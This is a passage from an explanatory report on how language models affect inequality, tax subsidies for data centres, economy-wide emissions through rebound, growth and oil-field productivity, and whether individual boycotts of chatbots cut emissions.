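There is little evidence on actual pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted employment rather than base pay. In Denmark, the earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. This suggests that the tools may help some people into better-paid work, but too few to raise average earnings. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) links exposure to AI with higher pay for less educated workers and lower pay for those with master's degrees or above. That would narrow the pay gap, but it is a correlation in one city.

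### Gains to owners

AI could narrow wage gaps while widening wealth gaps. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) attribute conflicting claims about AI and inequality to these two effects. AI could replace some of the work of highly paid people, which would lower their wages, but those people also own most of the capital that AI makes more profitable.

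Wealth is distributed much less equally than pay. The richest tenth of American households own 59% of the country's wealth and the poorer half own less than 3%, according to Barr. Stock ownership is even more concentrated, with the richest tenth holding nearly 90% of shares and the poorer half about 1%.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was worth less than $0.4 trillion at the end of 2022 and more than $4 trillion in 2025. If Americans owned all of it in the same proportions as they own shares overall, the rise would have given the richest tenth over $200,000 per household and the poorer half about $500. The true figures are lower because foreigners own part of Nvidia, and the gains exist only on paper until the shares are sold. A crash in Nvidia's share price would narrow the wealth gap without making poorer households any richer.

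The effect on income from work is probably much smaller so far. Workers' share of American business income fell from about 63% in 2000 to 57% in 2016, before LLMs were in use. Workers say LLMs save them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. If employers had turned all of that time into profit, workers' share would have fallen by another 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points.

How future gains are shared depends on competition. If many companies sell similar models, prices fall and customers keep most of the benefit. But large AI companies have advantages in data and computing power, and they can use their own models to develop better ones. Barr describes a scenario in which a few firms dominate and their owners collect most of the returns, but does not predict that it will happen.

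### Tax breaks and permanent jobs

More than 30 American states add to these gains by exempting data centres from tax, usually by waiving sales tax on servers. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $1 billion, of which $700 million is computing equipment. At a 6% sales tax, the exemption is worth $42 million. If the site employs 50 people, the state has given up $840,000 for each job, and it gives up more whenever the company replaces the servers.

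Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet employs about 50 people, roughly half of them contractors. About 1,500 people work on such a site at the peak of construction, but they leave when it is finished. Virginia's tax exemption for data centres cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against corporate subsidies, counted at least ten states in 2025 that were losing more than $100 million a year to such exemptions.

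Supporters reply that the data centres would otherwise go elsewhere. The Virginia auditors agreed in an earlier study, estimating that 90% of the exempted investment would not have come without the tax break. That is a good reason for one state to offer the tax break, but a poor one for the country, because most of those data centres would have opened in another state. Each state's offer also puts pressure on its neighbours to match it.

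Counties can gain from data centres even when the state does not, because many still charge them property tax. In one Virginia county, data centres provide almost a third of local revenue. The state's taxpayers bear the cost of the sales tax exemption, and a county with no data centres loses its share of that tax and gets nothing in return.

### Rich and poor countries

People in poor countries use AI less, partly because many are offline. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in 2025 that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income ones. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer global north and 14% in the global south used generative AI in late 2025.

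The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. This lower exposure protects workers in poor countries from disruption but limits what they can gain. IMF researchers later projected that AI would raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones, which would widen the gap between them even without job losses in poor countries.

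Countries that do outsourced office work could lose jobs. The Philippines, for example, employs well over a million people in call centres and other outsourced office work. If LLMs make each agent faster, foreign companies could need fewer of them, and the savings would go mainly to those companies and their customers abroad. The profits from selling AI also go mostly to American and Chinese companies.

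A free chatbot could still be more useful to a student without a good teacher than to one with a private tutor, but the Kenyan experiment shows that access does not guarantee a benefit.

### Externalities and changes in distribution

Most of these effects redistribute income and wealth and are not externalities in the strict sense. If a company replaces a clerk earning $40,000 a year with software that costs $10,000 a year, the clerk loses $40,000, the software company receives $10,000, and the employer or its customers keep $30,000. Economists sometimes call the clerk's loss a "pecuniary" externality because it comes through the labour market, but it is a transfer, as are higher share prices and tax exemptions.

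The transfers also come with some real economic losses. A clerk who spends six months looking for work produces nothing and may permanently lose skills. If the government pays unemployment benefit, other taxpayers bear part of a cost the employer did not consider. A dominant AI company that overcharges takes money from its customers and drives away some who would have paid a fair price.

The clearest externality is in training. A firm that trains a beginner pays the whole cost, but the worker may later take those skills to a competitor, so firms have some reason to train too few people. Simple tasks that beginners can do while they learn help to pay for the training. If LLMs take over those tasks, each firm may sensibly stop hiring beginners, and all of them may run short of experienced workers ten years later. This shortage is a plausible consequence of the fall in junior hiring, but the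 evidence is too recent to confirm it.

### Other drivers of inequality

Earlier economic changes had much larger measured effects on inequality than LLMs have so far. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022, *Econometrica*) estimated that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in wage differences between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. The table compares other estimates for the United States.

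| Driver | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Imports from China, 1999–2011 | 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs lost |
| Tax and spending law of 2025 | Resources of the poorest tenth down 3.1%, those of the richest tenth up 2.7% |
| LLMs, if employers cut a job for every job's worth of time saved | 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs lost |
| LLMs, measured effect on pay so far | Little or none |

The estimate for imports comes from Acemoglu and colleagues (2016), and the one for the 2025 law from the Congressional Budget Office. The estimate of job losses from LLMs is based on a workforce of about 160 million. It is a rough upper limit at present levels of use, and the true number is probably far lower.

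Housing has also mattered more to owners' incomes. The economist Matthew Rognlie showed in 2015 that the long-run rise in capital's share of income in large rich economies, after depreciation, came entirely from housing. By 2024, data centres had added at most a few dollars a month to electricity bills, which take a larger share of poor households' incomes. That is much less than the 2025 law took from the poorest tenth.

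LLMs have had less time to affect jobs and wages than any of these. Automation changed wages over 36 years, and ChatGPT is four years old. If workers eventually save twice as many hours and employers respond by cutting jobs, the upper limit on job losses rises to between 4.5 and 7 million, two to three times the losses from Chinese imports.

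## Does AI raise or lower emissions elsewhere in the economy?

AI probably changes emissions in the rest of the economy by more than data centres emit, but nobody has established whether it raises or lowers them. Published estimates range from a cut of 5.4 billion tonnes a year to an increase of 1.8 billion. Almost all of them are based on modelling rather than measurement, and they cover AI in general. Most of the claimed savings, and probably most of the extra oil attributed to AI, come from systems that are not LLMs.

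### Cheaper tasks, and more of them

When greater efficiency makes something cheaper, people tend to use more of it, and this rebound effect can outweigh the original saving. Suppose a data centre uses 100 GWh a year to answer requests, and a new model halves the energy per request. If the number of requests stays the same, consumption falls to 50 GWh. If lower prices bring 40% more requests, it falls only to 70 GWh. The extra requests use 20 of the 50 GWh saved, a rebound of 40%. If requests triple, consumption rises to 150 GWh, a rebound of 200%. Economists call a rebound above 100% "backfire" or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

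LLMs look like a case of backfire, in which greater efficiency leads to higher total energy use. The IEA estimates that energy per task falls tenfold each year, which by itself would have cut consumption at AI-focused data centres by 90%, but consumption rose by 50% in 2025. If cheaper computing caused all the extra work, the rebound was about 156% of the expected saving.

But cheaper computing can't explain all of the growth in use, since many people use free versions. If the number of users would have tripled anyway, the rebound was about 44%, because consumption per user fell by half when efficiency alone would have cut it by 90%. The rebound could be even lower, because people also use LLMs more when the models can do more, such as write and test software. These estimates are rough, since the sites also train models and run other kinds of AI.

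A proper test needs the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If prices fall in proportion to energy per task, total energy use rises only when the elasticity is above 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, collects estimates for cloud computing, though none for LLMs. One study put the elasticity at 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud customers in 2013, and later studies found 0.5 to 0.94 for most customers. At 1.2, a tenfold price cut would multiply use by 16 and raise energy consumption by about 60%. At 0.5, it would triple use and cut energy consumption by two thirds.

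Electricity is also a tiny part of the price of using an LLM. The power for Couch's $15 to $20 day with coding agents cost perhaps 15 cents, so saving electricity alone would hardly change the price. Prices fall because the software improvements that save energy also free up chips, which cost far more than the power they use.

Spencer and Singh (2026), in the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, call the pattern the Jevons paradox. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) says only that falling prices and rising use are "consistent with" such a rebound, and the data don't support a stronger claim. Forecasters expect growth in use to keep outpacing efficiency gains. Turkay, Pehlivan and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint*, modelled several paths to 2050. In all of them, energy per operation fell substantially, but AI's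 total electricity use still rose about tenfold.

### A bigger economy

AI could also raise emissions by making people richer, an effect John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calls indirect rebound. Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes his example of a family that buys an electric car and spends its fuel savings on a trip to Disney World. The trip can emit more than the car saves.

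Spencer and Singh's chapter of the IEA report estimates that growth caused by AI will raise world energy demand by 0.9% to 2.6% in 2035. The report's summary gives 1% to 4%, but this is probably a mistake, because that range matches, after rounding, the assumed increase in GDP of 1.3% to 3.8%.

The estimate starts with experiments that measure how much faster people finish tasks with AI. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used the results to estimate productivity gains in each industry, then traced the effects through trade to each country's GDP. Spencer and Singh's team put the extra GDP into the IEA's energy models, region by region. They estimated that energy demand would rise by 6 to 19 exajoules a year (one exajoule is 278 TWh), roughly what the United Kingdom and Japan, respectively, use now. If the extra energy were as carbon-intensive as today's, it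 would add about 350 million to 1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The low end is about the same as the IEA's projection for data centres in 2035.

Estimates of AI's effect on emissions elsewhere in the economy rely on unreliable inputs. Forecasts of AI's effect on GDP range from a gain of about 1% over ten years to growth of 18% a year if machines match people at everything. Spencer and Singh also list an experiment as showing that AI made programmers 19% faster, but the programmers took 19% longer.

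In these models, energy demand rises by about 0.7% for each 1% of extra GDP. The gains go mostly to office-based services in rich countries, which need little extra energy to grow. Energy use per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while income per person has risen by a quarter.

The IEA therefore thinks energy policies and technologies matter much more than AI-driven growth. By its figures, world GDP has grown by 3.3% a year since 2000 and energy demand by 1.9%, so the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by more than a quarter. An extra 0.9% to 2.6% is small by comparison. Even in the IEA's highest case for AI, energy demand in advanced economies stays level instead of declining.

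Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk reach a more alarming conclusion with the climate simulator En-ROADS. According to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), AI's own emissions add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100, and even cutting AI's energy intensity by three-quarters would barely reduce warming. But if AI eventually raises world output by 25%, expected warming rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

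Most of the disagreement comes from Sterman's assumption that AI raises output by 25%. If warming rises in proportion to output, the OECD's largest gain, 3.8%, would add about 0.05°C, half as much as AI's own emissions. Sterman's assumption isn't outlandish, because the OECD's gain is for 2035 and the simulator runs to 2100. Goldman Sachs has forecast a 7% gain in ten years, and at that rate the gain would reach 25% in just over three decades. Sterman's result also assumes no new climate policy. He says a meaningful carbon price and other measures could keep warming below 2°C even if AI transforms the economy.

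It is also odd to hold emissions from growth against AI in particular, because better schools and malaria vaccines make people richer too, and richer people buy more fuel. If a tonne of emissions causes $200 of climate damage, the extra emissions in the IEA's cases cause about 5 cents of damage for each extra dollar of output.

### What AI could save

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 EJ a year by 2035, or 3% of final energy consumption (the energy that reaches users), if companies and governments overcome the barriers to wider uptake. The estimate covers only existing applications in industry, transport and buildings. A Brazilian steelmaker, for example, uses AI to predict conditions inside the blast furnace so that operators can use less fuel.

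The IEA scaled up savings from individual cases like this to whole sectors. Early adopters probably have more to gain than the average company, so 13 EJ is closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills is their biggest barrier to using AI. Only 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, and policies that make electricity data open cover just 10% of consumption, so many AI systems would have little data to learn from. Incentives are also a problem. Regulators in many places let utilities earn a return on the money they invest in equipment, so a utility can earn more from a new power line than from software that makes the line unnecessary.

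According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, nothing now under way would ensure wide adoption of AI applications that cut emissions, and their total effect in 2035 could be marginal. Rebound effects could also cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars draw passengers away from buses and trains.

The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide adoption of AI could cut CO2 emissions from industry, transport and buildings by 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to the trade publication OGN News. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports that the agency's overall estimate was a cut of about 5% in energy-related emissions. The agency judged that the cuts could be far larger than data centres' emissions but far smaller than the world needs.

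### The study behind the "6 to 9%" cut

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year by 2035. People also cite the paper for the claim that AI could cut global emissions by 6% to 9%, but it contains no such percentage. That range probably comes from dividing the paper's estimate by world emissions, which are between 54 and 61 billion tonnes a year.

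Nicholas Stern, an economist at the London School of Economics, wrote the paper with colleagues there and at Systemiq, a sustainability consultancy. They studied three sectors that emit about half the world's greenhouse gases, and compared a 2035 scenario with AI to one in which governments only keep their announced climate pledges.

| Sector | What AI is assumed to do | Billion tonnes saved a year |
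|---|---|---|
| Power | Raise the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20% through better forecasting and grid management | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Improve the taste of alternative proteins and, in the ambitious case, make them as cheap as meat | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | Fill more seats through shared travel, and make electric cars cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 |

For food and cars, the team scored how affordable, attractive and accessible each clean product was, then judged how AI would change the scores. They converted the scores into market shares using a curve based on how earlier technologies spread. They projected that alternative proteins would reach 8% to 14% of the market without AI, 18% to 33% with it, and 27% to 50% in the most ambitious case.

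The result depends on what the team assumes AI will achieve. Over half of the 5.4 billion tonnes comes from people replacing meat and dairy with products that aren't yet tasty or cheap enough. Without food, the total is 2.3 to 2.4 billion tonnes. The power estimate is also optimistic, because better forecasting can reduce the solar and wind power that grids waste when they have too much, but it can't extend the hours of sunlight.

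Stern and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out rebound effects and any use of AI in polluting industries, and explain that their aim was to show the size of the possible reduction. Their underlying data are not public. They compare the savings with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions from data centres, a conservative comparison because most of that range is higher than the IEA's projection. Their work is still more transparent than earlier estimates from Microsoft with the consultancy PwC (1.5–4% by 2030) and Google with Boston Consulting Group (5–10%). Those estimates were not peer-reviewed, and both technology companies sell AI.

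### Cheaper oil and gas

AI can make oil fields more productive as well as solar farms, and the CO2 from the extra oil counts as enabled emissions. The main attempt to estimate these emissions is a study by Will Alpine and colleagues, published in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, the study puts the increase at 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of energy-related emissions in 2024.

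The team gathered data and forecasts of how much AI improves productivity in fossil fuels and renewables, and fed them into a model of the world economy. The model estimates how cheaper production changes prices, and how those prices change what people buy and how much fuel they burn. The 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes is a net figure for scenarios in which AI raises productivity in both industries, according to TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026). It excludes emissions from data centres, hardware and methane leaks.

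*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (Axios, 2026) reports that, across 64 scenarios, emissions fell only where AI did not help fossil fuel producers. For emissions to break even, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as fossil fuels. Fossil fuels still supply over 80% of the world's primary energy, so the same percentage gain applies to a much larger industry. In *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* (Scotten, 2026), study co-author Holly Alpine argues that slow permitting also holds renewables back and that AI does little to speed it up.

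Will and Holly Alpine are former Microsoft employees who run a campaign on enabled emissions, so they have a stake in the result, though the study is peer-reviewed and they worked with researchers at Purdue University. They somewhat overstate the comparison with data centres. They put enabled emissions at 3.3 to 13.3 times data centres' emissions, which implies that data centres emit about 140 million tonnes. If data centres emit 180 to 220 million tonnes, the ratio is roughly 2 to 10. The model also leaves out clean-energy breakthroughs that AI might bring, such as nuclear fusion. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised the team, told Axios that he didn't know how anyone could model those.

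The weakest part is the evidence on productivity. Oil companies do use AI, mainly to interpret seismic surveys, place wells and guide drills. Boston Consulting Group says it has cut the time to process a three-dimensional seismic survey from a year to about two weeks. Estimates of what this does to oil supply vary widely:

- The IEA estimates that AI could raise technically recoverable reserves by 5% and cut the cost of deepwater drilling by 10%, according to the technology news site DIGIT.
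- Goldman Sachs expects new American wells to cost about 30% less and recoverable reserves to grow by 8% to 20%, according to IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids*.
- The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the gain from existing fields worldwide at 470 billion barrels.
- Devon Energy, an American producer, reports a 25% improvement in production.

These are forecasts and company claims, and none of them measures oil that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. Energi Media's *A trillion more barrels of oil* quotes a critic of a much wilder claim, which promises a trillion barrels. The critic calculates that they would release 430 billion tonnes of CO2, but doubts that the software can deliver them.

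An extra barrel from one field also adds less than a barrel to world consumption. It lowers the price slightly, so buyers use more and other producers pump less. If buyers and other producers respond equally, consumption rises by half a barrel. Economic models like the Alpines' allow for this, but a simple count of reserves does not. Burning Wood Mackenzie's 470 billion barrels would emit about 200 billion tonnes of CO2, or five years of world energy emissions, but much of that oil would replace other oil or go unsold.

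The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, replied that its members are producing more energy while reducing emissions. That claim covers emissions from their own operations, but most of the carbon in oil is released when customers burn it. AI does help with leaks at oil and gas sites. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that a UN programme uses AI to find large methane leaks in satellite data and alert governments and companies. The UN compares the benefit so far to a year's emissions from almost 24 million cars. That is about 100 million tonnes of CO2e, around half of what data centres emit in a year.

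### Adding the estimates together

The table gives each estimate in billions of tonnes a year. Most are for 2035.

| Effect | Change in emissions |
|---|---|
| Electricity for data centres | +0.35 |
| Extra economic growth | +0.35 to +1.0 |
| Cheaper fossil fuels, after gains for renewables | +0.47 to +1.8 |
| Wide adoption of existing AI applications | −1.4 |
| AI in power, food and cars | −3.2 to −5.4 |

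The three increases add up to between 1.2 and 3.2 billion tonnes. With wide adoption of existing applications, the total would range from a small cut to a rise of 1.8 billion tonnes, and Stern's savings would turn it into a cut. But these sums double-count some things, such as the growth that comes from cheaper fuel. Spencer and Singh say the IEA's estimates can't simply be combined, because some are much less certain than others. The IEA includes data centres' electricity in the scenarios of its *World Energy Outlook*, but not the growth effect or the savings.

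Without new policies, AI seems more likely to cause a net rise in emissions elsewhere in the economy than a net fall, because oil companies and office employers already have good reasons to use it, while many of the savings need new meters, shared data or different rules for utilities. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that AI's emissions are growing now and its savings will arrive later, and that the warming in the meantime does lasting damage even if the savings eventually match the emissions.

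### How much of this comes from language models?

Nobody has divided the savings between LLMs and other AI, but most of them probably come from other AI. Spencer and Singh write that many commercial tools in the energy sector still use older kinds of machine learning, and that specialised models are typically much smaller than frontier models and use far less energy. Forecasting wind, controlling a furnace and searching for battery materials don't require an LLM. LLMs help with some of this work, for example by letting engineers search large collections of documents, and specialised models use some designs taken from LLMs. But the savings do little to justify LLMs' electricity use, since most of them would probably be available without it.

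Specialised models also do most of the seismic interpretation and drill steering that produce the extra oil, so critics can't attribute most enabled emissions to chatbots either. Of the three large indirect effects, LLMs are most clearly responsible for the growth effect, because the experiments behind it mostly tested LLMs on writing, programming and customer support.

*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* estimates that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e per page of text than a human writer. But the human figure is a share of the writer's total annual emissions, including heating and travel, based on the time it takes to write a page. Most of those emissions continue when a chatbot does the writing. The chatbot saves only the emissions from powering the writer's laptop, about 11 grams of CO2 an hour, and only if the writer switches the laptop off.

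### Do AI advertising and shopping assistants make people buy more?

There is little evidence on whether AI raises emissions by getting people to buy more. MIT Sloan's account of Sterman and Turliuk's work criticizes companies for using too much AI to keep people on their phones and make them "buy more stuff", but gives no measurement of the effect. Most systems that choose which advertisements people see are not LLMs, though companies increasingly use LLMs to write advertisements and answer shoppers' questions.

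In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), Lu Fang and colleagues report randomised trials on a large online shopping platform, where LLM tools such as a customer-service chatbot raised sales by 0 to 16%. The trials measured sales on only one platform, so some of the extra spending may have come from other shops or from the same customers' later purchases. Emissions rise only if people spend more in total or switch to things that emit more.

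Even a small effect on what people buy or how they travel could outweigh chatbots' direct emissions, because those are so low. At the world average of 330 grams of CO2 per dollar, $2.50 of extra spending emits about as much as a year of 20 prompts a day. If a shopping assistant led each of a billion users to spend an extra $100 a year, emissions would rise by about 33 million tonnes, compared with less than 1 million tonnes from the electricity used to answer their short prompts. Advice that led people to spend or drive less would lower emissions, and avoiding one 2.5-mile drive would offset a year of a user's prompts.

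## Does it help if people refuse to use language models?

Someone who stops using a chatbot probably avoids less than a kilogram of CO2 a year, and may avoid nothing while AI companies have more demand than their chips can serve. A heavy user of coding agents could avoid 100 kg or more a year by stopping. The best-known boycott of an AI company moved some customers to its rivals, and its organisers were not trying to cut emissions.

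### From a closed account to a power plant

Refusing to use language models can reduce emissions almost immediately. If the chips that would have answered a request sit idle, a power plant burns slightly less gas in the same minute. The energy saved is usually far less than the average energy per request, because a chip that handles several requests together draws nearly as much power with one fewer.

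The larger effect would take years, and it has four steps:

1. A company receives fewer requests.
2. Its revenue or user numbers fall.
3. The company and its investors buy fewer chips and build fewer data centres.
4. Utilities and developers build fewer gas plants, or run existing ones less.

Refusing to use language models doesn't help if other customers take the spare chips. Amazon's cloud business says it has sold its capacity into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes strong demand for AI at Alphabet and Microsoft. When every chip is busy, emissions depend on the number of chips, not on who uses them. A chatbot company that loses users can switch the freed chips to serving paying customers or training its next model.

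Companies may not lose revenue when people stop using chatbots, because most people use them for free. At Epoch AI's estimate of one second of chip time per reply, 20 prompts a day take about two hours of an H100's time a year, which would cost roughly $4 to rent. A free user who leaves therefore saves the company a few dollars a year, minus any advertising income. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* says that losing free users could still hurt a company by reducing investors' confidence, but doesn't know which effect is larger.

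Investment also depends more on expected demand than on this year's sales. According to Parekh's *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (2026), Amazon reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion in October 2026, meaning it spent that much more than its business brought in, and left its investment plans for the year unchanged. A few lost subscriptions won't change plans on that scale. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that infrastructure costs are making some companies rely more on capital markets. A boycott that worried lenders could therefore reduce investment by more than the lost revenue alone would, though none has yet done so.

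### What people do instead

The saving also depends on what replaces the chatbot, and someone who switches to another company's chatbot saves nothing. Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, put a Google search at about 0.04 Wh, so replacing a 0.3 Wh reply with a search saves at most 0.26 Wh. A laptop uses that much in half a minute, so the saving disappears if finding the answer takes half a minute longer.

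For paying users, the subscription money affects emissions more than the prompts do. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. If a former subscriber spends that on other things, the spending causes about 79 kg of CO2 emissions at the world average of 330 grams per dollar. If the AI company had used all $240 to rent chips at $2 an hour, running the chips would have emitted about 47 kg. Cancelling a subscription could therefore slightly raise total emissions, unless the person saves the money or gives it to something that cuts emissions.

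### Can one person make a difference?

Companies buy servers in batches, which raises an old philosophical question about whether a single consumer has any effect. Suppose a company orders another batch of servers for every 100,000 regular users, and each batch emits 80 tonnes of CO2 a year. When one person leaves, the company almost certainly orders the same number of servers, but there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the departure takes the total below the threshold and cancels a batch. The expected saving is 80,000 kg ÷ 100,000 = 0.8 kg of CO2 a year, the same as the person's average share.

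The philosopher Shelly Kagan made this argument about meat in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). In his example, a butcher orders another T chickens after roughly every T sales. Each buyer has about a 1 in T chance of triggering that order, so the expected harm is one chicken's suffering, whatever T is.

Opponents argue that supply chains absorb small changes in demand. Budolfson (2019), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines a man who always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 paper T-shirts a month and prints 20,000. He would print 25,000 only if sales passed 18,000, so one more sale has far less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing him to print 5,000 more. Budolfson finds similar slack in real industries. American ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and they feed the animals less when conditions worsen, so a tiny change in the price of beef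 hardly affects the size of the herd.

The same person leaving the chatbot could have very different effects depending on the company's spare capacity:

| Situation | Chance that one departure cancels a batch | Expected saving, kg a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how close demand is to a threshold | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 |
| Demand is known to be close to a threshold | 1 in 10,000 | 8 |
| The company keeps a large reserve of servers | 1 in 10 million | 0.008 |

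Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that Kagan's sum can fail but think that Budolfson's conclusion is usually wrong. They cite an estimate that a million extra chicken purchases lead farmers to raise about 760,000 more birds. The expected effects of those purchases must add up to 760,000 birds, so they average 0.76 each. If some purchases have an expected effect near zero, others must have one above 0.76. Unless a buyer has a reason to think that their purchase is among the ineffective ones, 0.76 is a sensible guess. A shop worker who knows exactly when the shop reorders might have such a reason, but most customers don't.

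The reasoning is sound, but it applies only where large changes in demand change production. Over several years this is surely true of LLMs, since companies would build fewer data centres if half their users left. It may not be true during a shortage, because other customers would use the freed capacity. Nobody has estimated the LLM equivalent of the 0.76. A chatbot user who quit would avoid about 0.6 kg a year if it were also 0.76, and about 80 grams if it were 0.1.

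Philosophers make the same arguments about personal emissions. *Re-defining Sustainability* contrasts Bernward Gesang, who thinks one person's emissions may make no morally relevant difference, with Howard Nye, who defends the expected-effects view. Katz, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that a purchase can contribute to a harm even if the harm would have happened anyway, so a buyer can be complicit without making a difference.

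de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, applies both kinds of argument to universities that consider banning generative AI. Developers would train the same models anyway, and one university's effect on the climate is practically zero. If taking part in a harmful system were enough to require a ban, universities would have to give up much else that they do.

Using AI might also encourage others to use it. Masley supposes that each user causes ten friends to send as many prompts as the user does. This raises the emissions attributed to each prompt tenfold, to 2.8 grams, and an American would still have to send 200 prompts a day to raise their footprint by 1%. The friends might recruit others in turn, but about a billion people already use chatbots, so many of those recruits would have started anyway.

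### Savings per hour of effort

The table shows the estimated CO2 a person avoids for each extra hour a change takes. The times are assumptions, and the LLM rows are calculated as if no other customer uses the spare capacity.

| Change, kept up for a year | Extra time | kg avoided | kg per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sending 20 prompts a day | 122 hours (one minute a prompt) | 0.8 | 0.007 |
| Stop using coding agents at Couch's rate | 240 hours (one hour a working day) | 120 | 0.5 |
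| Cut that agent use by a third | 4 hours (one minute a working day) | 40 | 10 |
| Take a bus that runs anyway for one 10-mile trip a week | 26 hours (half an hour a trip) | 165 | 6 |
| Turn the heating down by 1°C | A few minutes | 150 | Over 1,000 |

Counting hours leaves out some sacrifices, such as the discomfort of a cooler house. Still, a light user achieves almost nothing by giving up chatbots, since one weekly bus trip saves as much as 200 people doing so.

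For the heavy agent user, the answer depends on whether the agents save time. If they save an hour a day and that hour is worth $50, quitting costs $12,000 a year to avoid 120 kg of emissions. That is $100,000 a tonne, when a tonne causes perhaps $200 of damage. If the agents save no time, quitting avoids the same 120 kg and saves a bill of around $4,000.

Some people already weigh the harm of language models against the time they save. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), 45 of 210 responses raised ethical concerns, often about the environment. One scientist wrote that the harm "isn't worth the small amount of time they would save me".

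### Smaller models and shorter tasks

Rottenberg and colleagues recommend asking whether a task needs AI at all, choosing small specialised tools, and keeping prompts and answers short. In an ordinary chat, the length of the answer matters most. At the energy rates Patkar and colleagues assume for GPT-4o, cutting 50 words from a prompt saves about 0.014 Wh, while halving a 500-token reply saves 0.2 Wh. Agents mostly re-read stored context, so starting a new session for each task should save more than writing shorter instructions.

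Patkar and colleagues tested a chatbot with three modes, from "Energy-efficient" to "Performance", that showed users an energy estimate for each reply. Eleven people used it for five days and chose the efficient mode for 155 of their 278 prompts. The team estimates that the prompts used 165 Wh, 47% less than if everyone had used only Performance mode. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts were sent in Performance mode, but they accounted for about 89% of the energy. Three heavy users accounted for 77% of the total.

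This is weak evidence of a real saving, because the participants came from the researchers' own networks and nobody knows how often they would have picked the largest model without the switch. The 145 Wh saved is also tiny. Generating it emits about 54 grams of CO2, as much as driving 300 yards.

Just showing people their footprint had less effect. *GPTFootprint* (2025) describes a small trial of a tool that translated ChatGPT use into cups of water and hours of light from a bulb. Participants found it eye-opening, but four used ChatGPT less, four used it more and one used it the same amount. Several said their own use hardly mattered.

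### An energy label with a side effect

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) reports the largest experiment on energy disclosure. Klesel and Messer asked 365 people in Britain to choose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Some participants also saw an energy label like those on European fridges, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B.

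The share of people who chose the smaller model was 4.7% without the label and 39.3% with it. The label had a stronger effect on people who cared more about the environment. Patkar and colleagues assume that GPT-4o mini uses 12% as much energy as GPT-4o. At that ratio, a shift of this size would cut energy use by about a third.

Both options secretly ran the same model, GPT-4o mini, yet people who chose the "efficient" one were less satisfied (a median score of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its answers lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expect worse answers perceive them as worse. That is plausible, but people picked their own option, so those who chose the "efficient" one may have differed in other ways.

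The saving could disappear if dissatisfied users then send the same question to the large model, since the two replies together use more energy than the large model's alone. Klesel and Messer suggest making the small model the default, or using software that sends each request to the smallest model able to handle it, so that users wouldn't have to choose. The task in the experiment was also short and unimportant, and people may ignore a label when they want legal or medical advice.

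### QuitGPT and earlier boycotts

The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026. Its organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's leadership and to government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February.

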